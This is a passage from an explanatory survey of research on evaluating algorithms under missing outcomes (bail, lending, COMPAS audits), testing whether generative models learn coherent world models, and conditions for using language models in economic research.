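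An estimate of 19 percent is more useful to a policymaker than a range from 13 to 46 percent, but it depends on assuming a straight line, which the data don't require. If half of the 100 people jailed by the lenient judge would have missed court, the rate for the first judge's jailed defendants would be 29 percent. Extrapolation is safer when some judges release nearly everyone, because few outcomes are missing. Rambachan objects that when no judge is that lenient, the answer may depend heavily on the curve the researcher chooses.

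### Auditing models that are almost equally accurate

In an audit of an algorithm, one question is whether a different model could have done the job with smaller gaps between groups. Coston, Rambachan and Chouldechova (2021), in *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels*, start from the fact that many models can have nearly the same overall accuracy but make different predictions about individuals. They search among all the models of a given type whose accuracy is close to that of the model in use:

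min over f of disparity(f), subject to loss(f) ≤ ε

Here f is a prediction function, loss(f) is its average error, and ε is the largest error the user will accept. Replacing the minimum with a maximum gives the other end of the range. Coston and her co-authors limit the error and minimise the disparity, rather than limiting the disparity and minimising the error, because a bank may know what default rate it can tolerate but not what gap in credit scores would be acceptable.

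The range also has a legal use. In American law, a company whose practice disadvantages a protected group may defend it as a business necessity, but that defence is harder to sustain if an equally accurate model would have produced a smaller gap.

They tried this on COMPAS, a commercial tool that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, using records from Broward County, Florida. COMPAS can use up to 137 characteristics. The alternative models used only age and the number of prior offences, and their error in training was within 1 percent of COMPAS's. The table gives the average predicted risk for Black defendants minus the average for white defendants, in percentage points.

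| Defendants compared | Smallest gap among the alternatives | Largest gap among the alternatives | COMPAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | −6.0 | 12.0 | 19.4 |
| Those who reoffended | 4.9 | 12.5 | 15.6 |
| Those who did not | 4.4 | 11.7 | 17.4 |

COMPAS had a larger gap than any alternative on all three measures, so it is hard to defend its gaps as necessary for accuracy. But among people who did not reoffend, every alternative also gave Black defendants a higher average risk. The audit leaves out defendants who stayed in jail, because the data contain neither their characteristics nor their outcomes.

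To handle selective labels in lending, Coston and her co-authors assume that the recorded characteristics account for past decisions. Under that assumption, applicants with identical files have the same default risk whether or not they got a loan, so a model trained on the borrowers can fill in the missing outcomes. They used 7,414 applications for personal loans at Commonwealth Bank of Australia. The bank had funded 44.9 percent of them, and 2 percent of the funded loans (fewer than 70) had defaulted within five months.

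Since nobody knows how applicants who were denied funding would have repaid, the researchers simulated funding decisions and defaults from the recorded characteristics. Their method reduced the gap in predicted risk between applicants from disadvantaged regions and others, and was about as accurate as the standard models. Checking the models only on funded applicants understated the gaps. However, the simulation is a favourable test because it makes the assumption about past decisions true by design, while real loan officers may know things that the files omit.

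### When the files leave something out

Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy (2022), in *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding*, drop that assumption. They let rejected applicants be riskier or safer than borrowers with identical files, within limits that the researcher has to state. For people with characteristics x,

μ*(x) = μ₁(x) + π₀(x) × δ(x)

where μ*(x) is the default risk for all applicants, μ₁(x) is the default rate among those who got a loan, π₀(x) is the share who did not, and δ(x) is the difference in risk between the people without loans and the people with them. Everything on the right except δ(x) is in the data. Setting δ(x) to zero brings back the earlier assumption.

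In the Australian sample, with no limit on δ, the default rate for all applicants could be anywhere from 0.9 to 56 percent, a range too wide to be useful to a bank. The range narrows to 2 to 4.2 percent if applicants without loans would default at one to three times the borrowers' rate of 2 percent.

Researchers can justify the limits in three ways. They can assume a multiple, as in this example. They can use a related outcome that they observe for everyone, such as credit card default, and assume that it is equally informative about people with and without loans. Or they can use random variation in who made the decision, as in the New York study. Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy show how to turn any of these limits into a range for a model's accuracy, its error rates and the differences between groups.

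They applied the method to personal loan applications at the same bank. Changing the assumed limits considerably changed which applicants the model classed as high-risk. When they ignored unrecorded factors, an existing credit score seemed more accurate for higher-income applicants than for lower-income ones. They then calculated how strong the unrecorded factors would have to be for this difference to disappear. An auditor can't determine their true strength from the data, but can ask the bank's staff whether the calculated strength is believable. This gives a bank and its regulator a specific question to discuss, though they may well disagree about the answer.

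### Judge, algorithm or both

Rambachan's New York draft also examines what would happen if an algorithm replaced the judges. He scores each option by its social welfare, which falls when people miss hearings and when people who would have appeared are jailed. Because some outcomes are missing, he gets a range of welfare values for each option, and he compares the lowest values.

For the judges who failed his test, he simulated an algorithm that decided only the cases of the safest and riskiest defendants and left the rest to the judge. Worst-case welfare never fell, whatever weight he gave to jailing someone unnecessarily relative to a missed hearing, and for some weights it rose by as much as 20 percent. Replacing the judges entirely also helped for most weights, but it brought no gain or a loss when unnecessary jailing counted as 0.3 to 0.8 times as bad as a missed hearing. For some weights,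 the loss was as large as 25 percent. A likely reason is that the judges had useful information about medium-risk defendants that the algorithm lacked.

An algorithm with a better worst case than the judge's won't necessarily produce better results, because the two worst cases make contradictory assumptions about the same people. The judge's decisions look worst if everyone in jail would have appeared in court, while an algorithm that releases some of those people looks worst if they would have absconded. The simulation also assumes that the court follows the algorithm exactly. Rambachan and Ludwig call this a thought exercise, because judges would make the final decision in practice.

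Judges often overrule such tools. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, found that 90 percent of the bail judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of these judges' overrides were no better than random. The other 10 percent beat it on both accuracy and fairness. Banning overrides would therefore improve most judges' decisions but make the best judges' decisions worse.

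Randomised trials avoid much of the guesswork because researchers can compare what happens to people with and without the tool. Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, randomly gave child-protection workers access to an algorithm when deciding which reports to investigate. Child injuries fell by 29 percent, and the workers paid better attention to other information that the tool highlighted. In Northampton County, Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo (2026), in *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, ran a trial with 4,752 referrals. When supervisors saw a risk score, the children at highest predicted risk received more services and foster-care placements, and later reports of maltreatment fell. The researchers found no evidence that the scores widened racial disparities. These trials are stronger evidence for giving people an algorithm's advice than the New York simulation is for letting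 an algorithm decide, but neither tested full automation.

The best division of work may also depend on what happens at other stages, as in Rambachan's study of child protection in Michigan. In another project, which he listed as work in progress in May 2026, he is studying with Nikhil Agarwal, Simon Hodson and Yucheng Shang whether people can add value even when algorithms outperform them. In principle they can, because someone who is less accurate overall may still notice a decisive fact in one case out of twenty. To benefit, an office would need a way to recognise that case without letting the person overrule the algorithm in the other nineteen.

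## Controlled tests of generative models and of the people who use them

A bail algorithm predicts one outcome, and it is hard to evaluate because many of the outcomes are missing. People use generative models, by contrast, for too many tasks to test them all, so users have to judge from a few tasks how a model will do on the rest. That judgement would be safer if the model had a world model, an implicit representation of the states of a domain and the rules for moving between them. Rambachan and his co-authors look for world models in domains with known rules, such as board games and street maps, where they can check every answer.

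### Why legal moves prove little

A common test gives a model the opening of a game and checks whether its next move is legal. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen, Rambachan, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024) show that this test can be very weak. They imagine a version of Connect Four with seven columns that each hold 1,000 disks, in which play continues until the board is full. A program that gives every column the same probability, regardless of earlier moves, contains no information about the board. It still predicts a legal move in more than 99 percent of positions, because columns are rarely full.

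The paper proves that a model that perfectly predicts the legal moves in every position has recovered the rules. An almost perfect model may still be far from recovering them, because two different positions can allow the same next few moves and differ only much later. The Myhill-Nerode theorem, a classic result in formal language theory, guarantees that some sequence of moves distinguishes the two positions. That sequence may be long, so a good test has to look beyond the next move.

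### Two routes to the same corner

The researchers turned this idea into two tests, which are easiest to explain with a street map. Suppose one taxi reaches a corner by driving north and then east, and another reaches it by driving east and then north. If they have the same destination, they can take exactly the same routes from there. The compression test checks whether a model's predictions reflect this. It draws 30 continuations that the model allows after the first route, meaning that every turn has a probability above 1 percent, and the pair fails if the model doesn't allow even one of them after the second route.

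The distinction test uses routes to two different corners, A and B. Some continuations are legal from A but not from B, and the test compares the real ones with the model's:

recall = share of the real A-only continuations that the model also treats as A-only

precision = share of the model's A-only continuations that really are A-only

Vafa and colleagues took the start and end points of taxi rides in Manhattan and generated directions between them on a map with 4,580 intersections. They trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on three kinds of route. A perfect map would score 1 in every column.

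| Routes used in training | Next turn legal | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Shortest routes in simulated traffic | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random routes | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The first model found the shortest route for 97 percent of new trips, so it would have seemed excellent to anyone using it for directions. The random-route model scored a perfect 1 on compression when the researchers looked only one turn ahead, but 0.50 when they looked further.

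They also drew the map implied by 6,400 of the random-route model's journeys. Their method added a false street only when a journey couldn't be drawn with real ones. The map still had streets running in impossible directions and flyovers crossing other streets. To check whether occasional errors alone could explain this, they added random errors at the same rate to journeys from the true map. The map drawn from those journeys looked much more like Manhattan.

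The problem appeared in use when the researchers created detours by replacing some turns at random with other legal turns. When they replaced 1 percent of turns, the share of valid journeys from the shortest-route model fell from 99 to 69 percent. At 10 percent of turns, it was 8 percent. The random-route model did far better, with 97 percent of its journeys valid even when they replaced half the turns.

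That last result complicates the paper's claim that incoherent maps make models fragile. The random-route model failed half the compression tests and implied a badly warped map, yet it handled most detours. For rerouting, telling corners apart may matter more than recognising that two routes lead to the same corner. The distinction test also disadvantages the two models trained on efficient routes, since they may give a legal but roundabout turn a negligible probability because their training data contained none.

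Some of the incoherence may come from how the researchers trained the models. For *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025), another team reran the taxi benchmark with six passes through the data, because performance generally hadn't levelled off after the original study's single pass. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) found that training a model to predict several steps at once improved its compression score.

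### Othello and seating plans

The choice of training data can matter even more. Vafa and colleagues tested two existing transformers that play the board game Othello, one trained on championship games and one on synthetic games. Older tests rated them about equally. On compression, the synthetic-game model scored 0.98 and the championship model 0.00. When the researchers replaced 10 percent of moves with other legal ones, the synthetic-game model still completed 97 percent of its games legally, while the championship model completed only 5 percent.

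A transformer can recover the structure of a game from lists of moves alone. Strong players reach only a narrow range of positions, which may be why training on their games worked less well.

The paper's only test of general-purpose language models used puzzles about three people in three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle in which the clues fixed the whole seating plan. The researchers also gave it two different sets of clues that left the same plans possible, and asked whether further statements could be true. Its answers matched across the two sets in only 21 percent of cases. GPT-4 is long out of date, but the result shows that large models, too, can solve a task without representing it coherently.

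### What law does an orbit model learn?

The compression and distinction tests examine a finished model on the task it learned. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Peter Chang, Rambachan and Mullainathan ask how a model adapts to a new task. A small set of examples is consistent with many rules, so the model has to extrapolate, and its inductive bias is the way it tends to do so. If it has learned Newton's mechanics, it should extrapolate in ways that Newton's mechanics allows.

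Their inductive bias probe starts with a trained model and a candidate world model. The researchers invent a small task whose answers depend only on the state of that world. In Othello, for instance, they assign each board a 0 or a 1 at random. They train a copy of the model on 100 examples, record its answers for new cases, and repeat this with 100 different tasks. Two measures summarise the answers:

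respecting state = P(same answer | same state)

distinguishing state = 1 − P(same answer | different states)

A model that gave the same answer every time would score 1 on the first and 0 on the second.

For the main experiment, they trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated sequences of planets moving around a sun. The model predicted positions in new solar systems almost perfectly (R² above 0.9999). They then adapted copies of it to small tasks based on the planets' masses, relative positions and relative velocities, the only quantities needed to apply Newton's mechanics. The copies often gave similar answers for orbits in very different states and different answers for orbits in similar states.

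Next they trained the model to predict the force between a planet and its sun, which Newton's law gives as

F = G × m₁ × m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses, r is the distance and G is a constant. A program searched for the formula that best described the model's predictions. For five samples of solar systems it found five different formulas, none of them Newton's. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)), which leaves out distance altogether. A simple method that had access to the true masses and positions led to Newton's law all five times, so the examples contained enough information to find it.

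The Othello results are harder to interpret. The models seemed to group boards by which moves were legal next, which is enough to predict moves. Across several types of network, those with better probe scores also did better on new tasks about the board. But a transformer with no Othello training scored about the same as one trained on Othello for respecting state (0.71 against 0.70) and higher for distinguishing it (0.84 against 0.62). The trained one was much better at learning to say which colour had more tiles, with 96 percent accuracy against 75 percent, so it had evidently learned something useful about the board that the probe did not detect.

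### From Kepler to Newton

In February 2026, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues replied in *From Kepler to Newton*, which traced the orbit model's failure to specific design choices. The original model divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated each bin as a separate word, so at the start of training, neighbouring points were no more related than distant ones. Even after training, the model's internal map of space was poor, and without accurate distances it couldn't calculate gravity. Continuous coordinates solved this, but small errors then built up until the planet flew off. Adding noise to the training data made the model robust to such errors.

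These changes still didn't produce Newton's law. A model that saw the last 100 positions fitted an ellipse and continued the curve, much as the astronomer Johannes Kepler had described orbits before Newton explained them. When Liu and his co-authors let the model see only the last two positions, its internal values tracked the gravitational force almost exactly, with an R² of about 0.999. The physics suggests why. If r₁ and r₂ are a planet's last two positions, recorded a short time Δt apart, the next one is roughly

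r₃ ≈ 2r₂ − r₁ + a × Δt²

where a is the acceleration due to gravity. With just two positions to go on, the natural way to predict the third is to work out a.

This is good evidence that the earlier failure was not a fixed limit of transformers, but weaker evidence that the redesigned model would apply Newton's law to a new task. Liu and his co-authors used linear probes, which check whether a weighted sum of a model's internal values matches a chosen quantity. But a model can contain a quantity without using it to extrapolate, and they didn't run the inductive bias probe. Every sun in their data also had the same mass, so the model never had to learn how force depends on mass. The model that fitted ellipses made better long-range forecasts than the Newtonian one, so a developer choosing between them on accuracy would have rejected the Newtonian model.

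In *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026) used a similar set-up, with coordinates still divided into bins. They trained the model to estimate both the next position and angular momentum, which stays constant along an orbit. Its forecasts improved, although it didn't use the angular momentum estimate when making them. They also found that a model can get better at estimating a physical quantity without its long-range forecasts becoming more reliable.

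### Does an incoherent map matter?

Most of these results come from small models trained on one domain. A large language model has also learned from physics textbooks, and a user can tell it the rule. Vafa, Chang, Rambachan and Mullainathan also tested three large models from 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro). Each model received 450 positions from each of five solar systems, with the force given for ten of them, and had to predict the rest. Most of the predictions were poor. However, the prompt didn't say that the missing numbers were forces, so this small test shows little about whether the models could apply Newton's law when asked to.

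Newer models still fail to track a changing world reliably. In *Grid-Bench*, Xu, Song and colleagues (2026) gave six language models a grid of about 250 cells, the rules for changing it and a list of changes, and asked for the final grid. GPT-5.6 Sol got the whole grid right 95 percent of the time after one change and 13 percent of the time after 64. One wrong cell counted as failure, and the models had no tools. If allowed to run code, a model could have solved the task by writing a short simulation. Because the test supplies the rules, it measures how reliably a model applies them rather than whether it has learned any.

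A model that finds the shortest route 97 percent of the time works well for someone who needs ordinary directions, however strange its implied map. For that user, testing the model on ordinary trips would be enough. The map matters when conditions change, as with detours, or when scientists hope to learn about the world from the model itself.

### Where people expect a model to succeed

People decide which tasks to give a model, and they often decide on the basis of a few answers. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, write a model's performance in use as

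performance = Σ h(x | f) × t(x, f)

where h(x | f) is the share of use that goes to question x once people have seen something of model f, and t(x, f) is 1 if the model answers correctly and 0 if it doesn't. A better model raises t, but it can also change h for the worse.

Suppose one model can do only arithmetic, and a second can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but fails at single-variable calculus, which is simpler. A user recognizes the first model's limits and gives it only arithmetic questions, all of which it gets right. The same user sees the second model solve a multivariable problem, assumes it can do all mathematics, and gives it equal numbers of arithmetic, single-variable and multivariable questions. The second model gets a third of them wrong, even though it can do everything the first can and more.

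The researchers ran an online survey to find out how people make such inferences. Respondents estimated the chance that an unnamed language model would answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and could then revise their estimate. The survey collected 18,972 of these generalizations, with questions from 79 tasks in two standard benchmarks. People didn't change their estimates for most randomly chosen pairs of questions, so the researchers focused later rounds on pairs that were likely to prompt a change.

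They then scored eight language models on how well people's confidence matched the models' actual answers. For a user who would rely on a model when at least 50 percent confident, GPT-4 had the best score, 0.569. For a user who needed 99 percent confidence because mistakes had serious consequences, the scoring rule gave a wrong answer 99 times the weight of a right one. GPT-4 then came last with 0.379, behind Alpaca, a much smaller model, with 0.392. At that setting, the score depends almost entirely on how much people doubt the answers that turn out to be wrong, and GPT-4's successes had made people slightly too confident in those answers.

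The gap was small, and the comparison used confidence levels predicted by a language model trained on the survey, not levels reported by respondents. All eight models are now obsolete, so the ranking is only of historical interest. The calculus example would still apply to a current model that makes mistakes where people don't expect them.

### What a benchmark score can promise

A benchmark is a standard set of test questions. Someone who hears that a model did well on a chemistry benchmark may expect it to handle other chemistry tasks, as a person with that score probably could. In a version of *Large Language Models* revised in December 2025, Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2024) argue that this inference is unsafe. They cite a 2025 study by Mancoridis and others in which a model correctly defined an ABAB rhyme scheme and then wrote poems that broke it. In other studies they cite,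 models answered multiple-choice questions correctly until the order of the options changed.

*Grid-Bench* gives a newer example of how models with similar scores can make very different errors. After eight changes to the grid, Kimi K2.5 and MiniMax M2.5 produced a perfect result about equally often. But among the 84 cases where both models returned a wrong grid, Kimi typically had 14 wrong cells and MiniMax 67. Kimi would be much more useful to a person who was going to correct the output.

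Ludwig and colleagues accept that benchmarks have been very effective for developing better models, but they object to using a score to forecast performance on a task the benchmark doesn't contain. Many of their examples involve models from 2023 and 2024, so the examples are better evidence that a model with a high score can still make such errors than of how often current models make them.

### Conditions for using a model in research

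Ludwig and colleagues set out the conditions under which economists can safely use language models in research without knowing how the models work inside or waiting for better benchmarks. These conditions depend on what the models are used for.

A researcher who wants to use a model to predict an outcome from a text needs to meet the condition of no training leakage, because a test is misleading if the model was trained on the test material. For each text, let q(T | D) be the chance that it was in the model's training data, given that the researcher picked it for the test, and let q(T) be the chance without that information. There is no leakage if the ratio q(T | D)/q(T) is 1, or if its departures from 1 are unrelated to how well the model predicts.

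The researchers asked GPT-4o to predict from short descriptions whether 10,000 bills in the US Congress had passed the House or the Senate. It was right about the House 91.2 percent of the time. Predicting failure every time would have been right 92.6 percent of the time, because only 7.4 percent of the bills passed. The researchers found better evidence of leakage when they gave GPT-4o half of each description and asked it to complete the rest. It reproduced 344 descriptions word for word, and still reproduced 330 when told to ignore anything after the bill's date.

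A safer approach is to test a model with fixed, published weights on documents written after its release. Confidential records that never became public can also work. If the aim is to learn about a known collection of texts, a random sample from it is enough, because the random draw is unrelated to what the model's developer collected.

The other purpose is measurement. For example, a model might label thousands of bills by topic so that a researcher can study which topics each party's bills cover. The labels stand in for a careful reader's judgement, and their errors may differ between the parties. Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan used five models and nine prompts to label financial headlines as good or bad news, then estimated how the labels related to share returns. Changing the model or the prompt could change the size of the relationship and even reverse its direction, so a researcher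 could keep trying prompts until the desired result appeared.

Their solution is to have people label a small random sample, and use it to estimate the model's errors:

corrected estimate = estimate from the model's labels − estimate of the same relationship in the model's errors

Suppose the model's labels put the share of bills about health 5 percentage points higher for Democrats than for Republicans. In the sample that people have checked, the labels overstate this difference by 2 points, so the corrected difference is 3 points.

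They tested the method on bills that trained readers had already labelled. In each of 1,000 simulations, they drew 5,000 bills and revealed the human labels for only 250. The uncorrected estimates were often badly biased, while the corrected ones were close to the truth on average, whichever model and prompt they used. The corrected estimates were also more precise than estimates from the 250 human labels alone, so the model's imperfect labels still added information. Results were similar with as few as 125 human labels.

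The correction is only as accurate as the human labels. Trained readers can agree on whether a bill concerns health or defence, but for a vaguer concept researchers may be unable to say which label is correct. Ludwig and his co-authors advise them to compare the model's answers with those of experts and study where they disagree, instead of treating the model's output as the definition of the concept.
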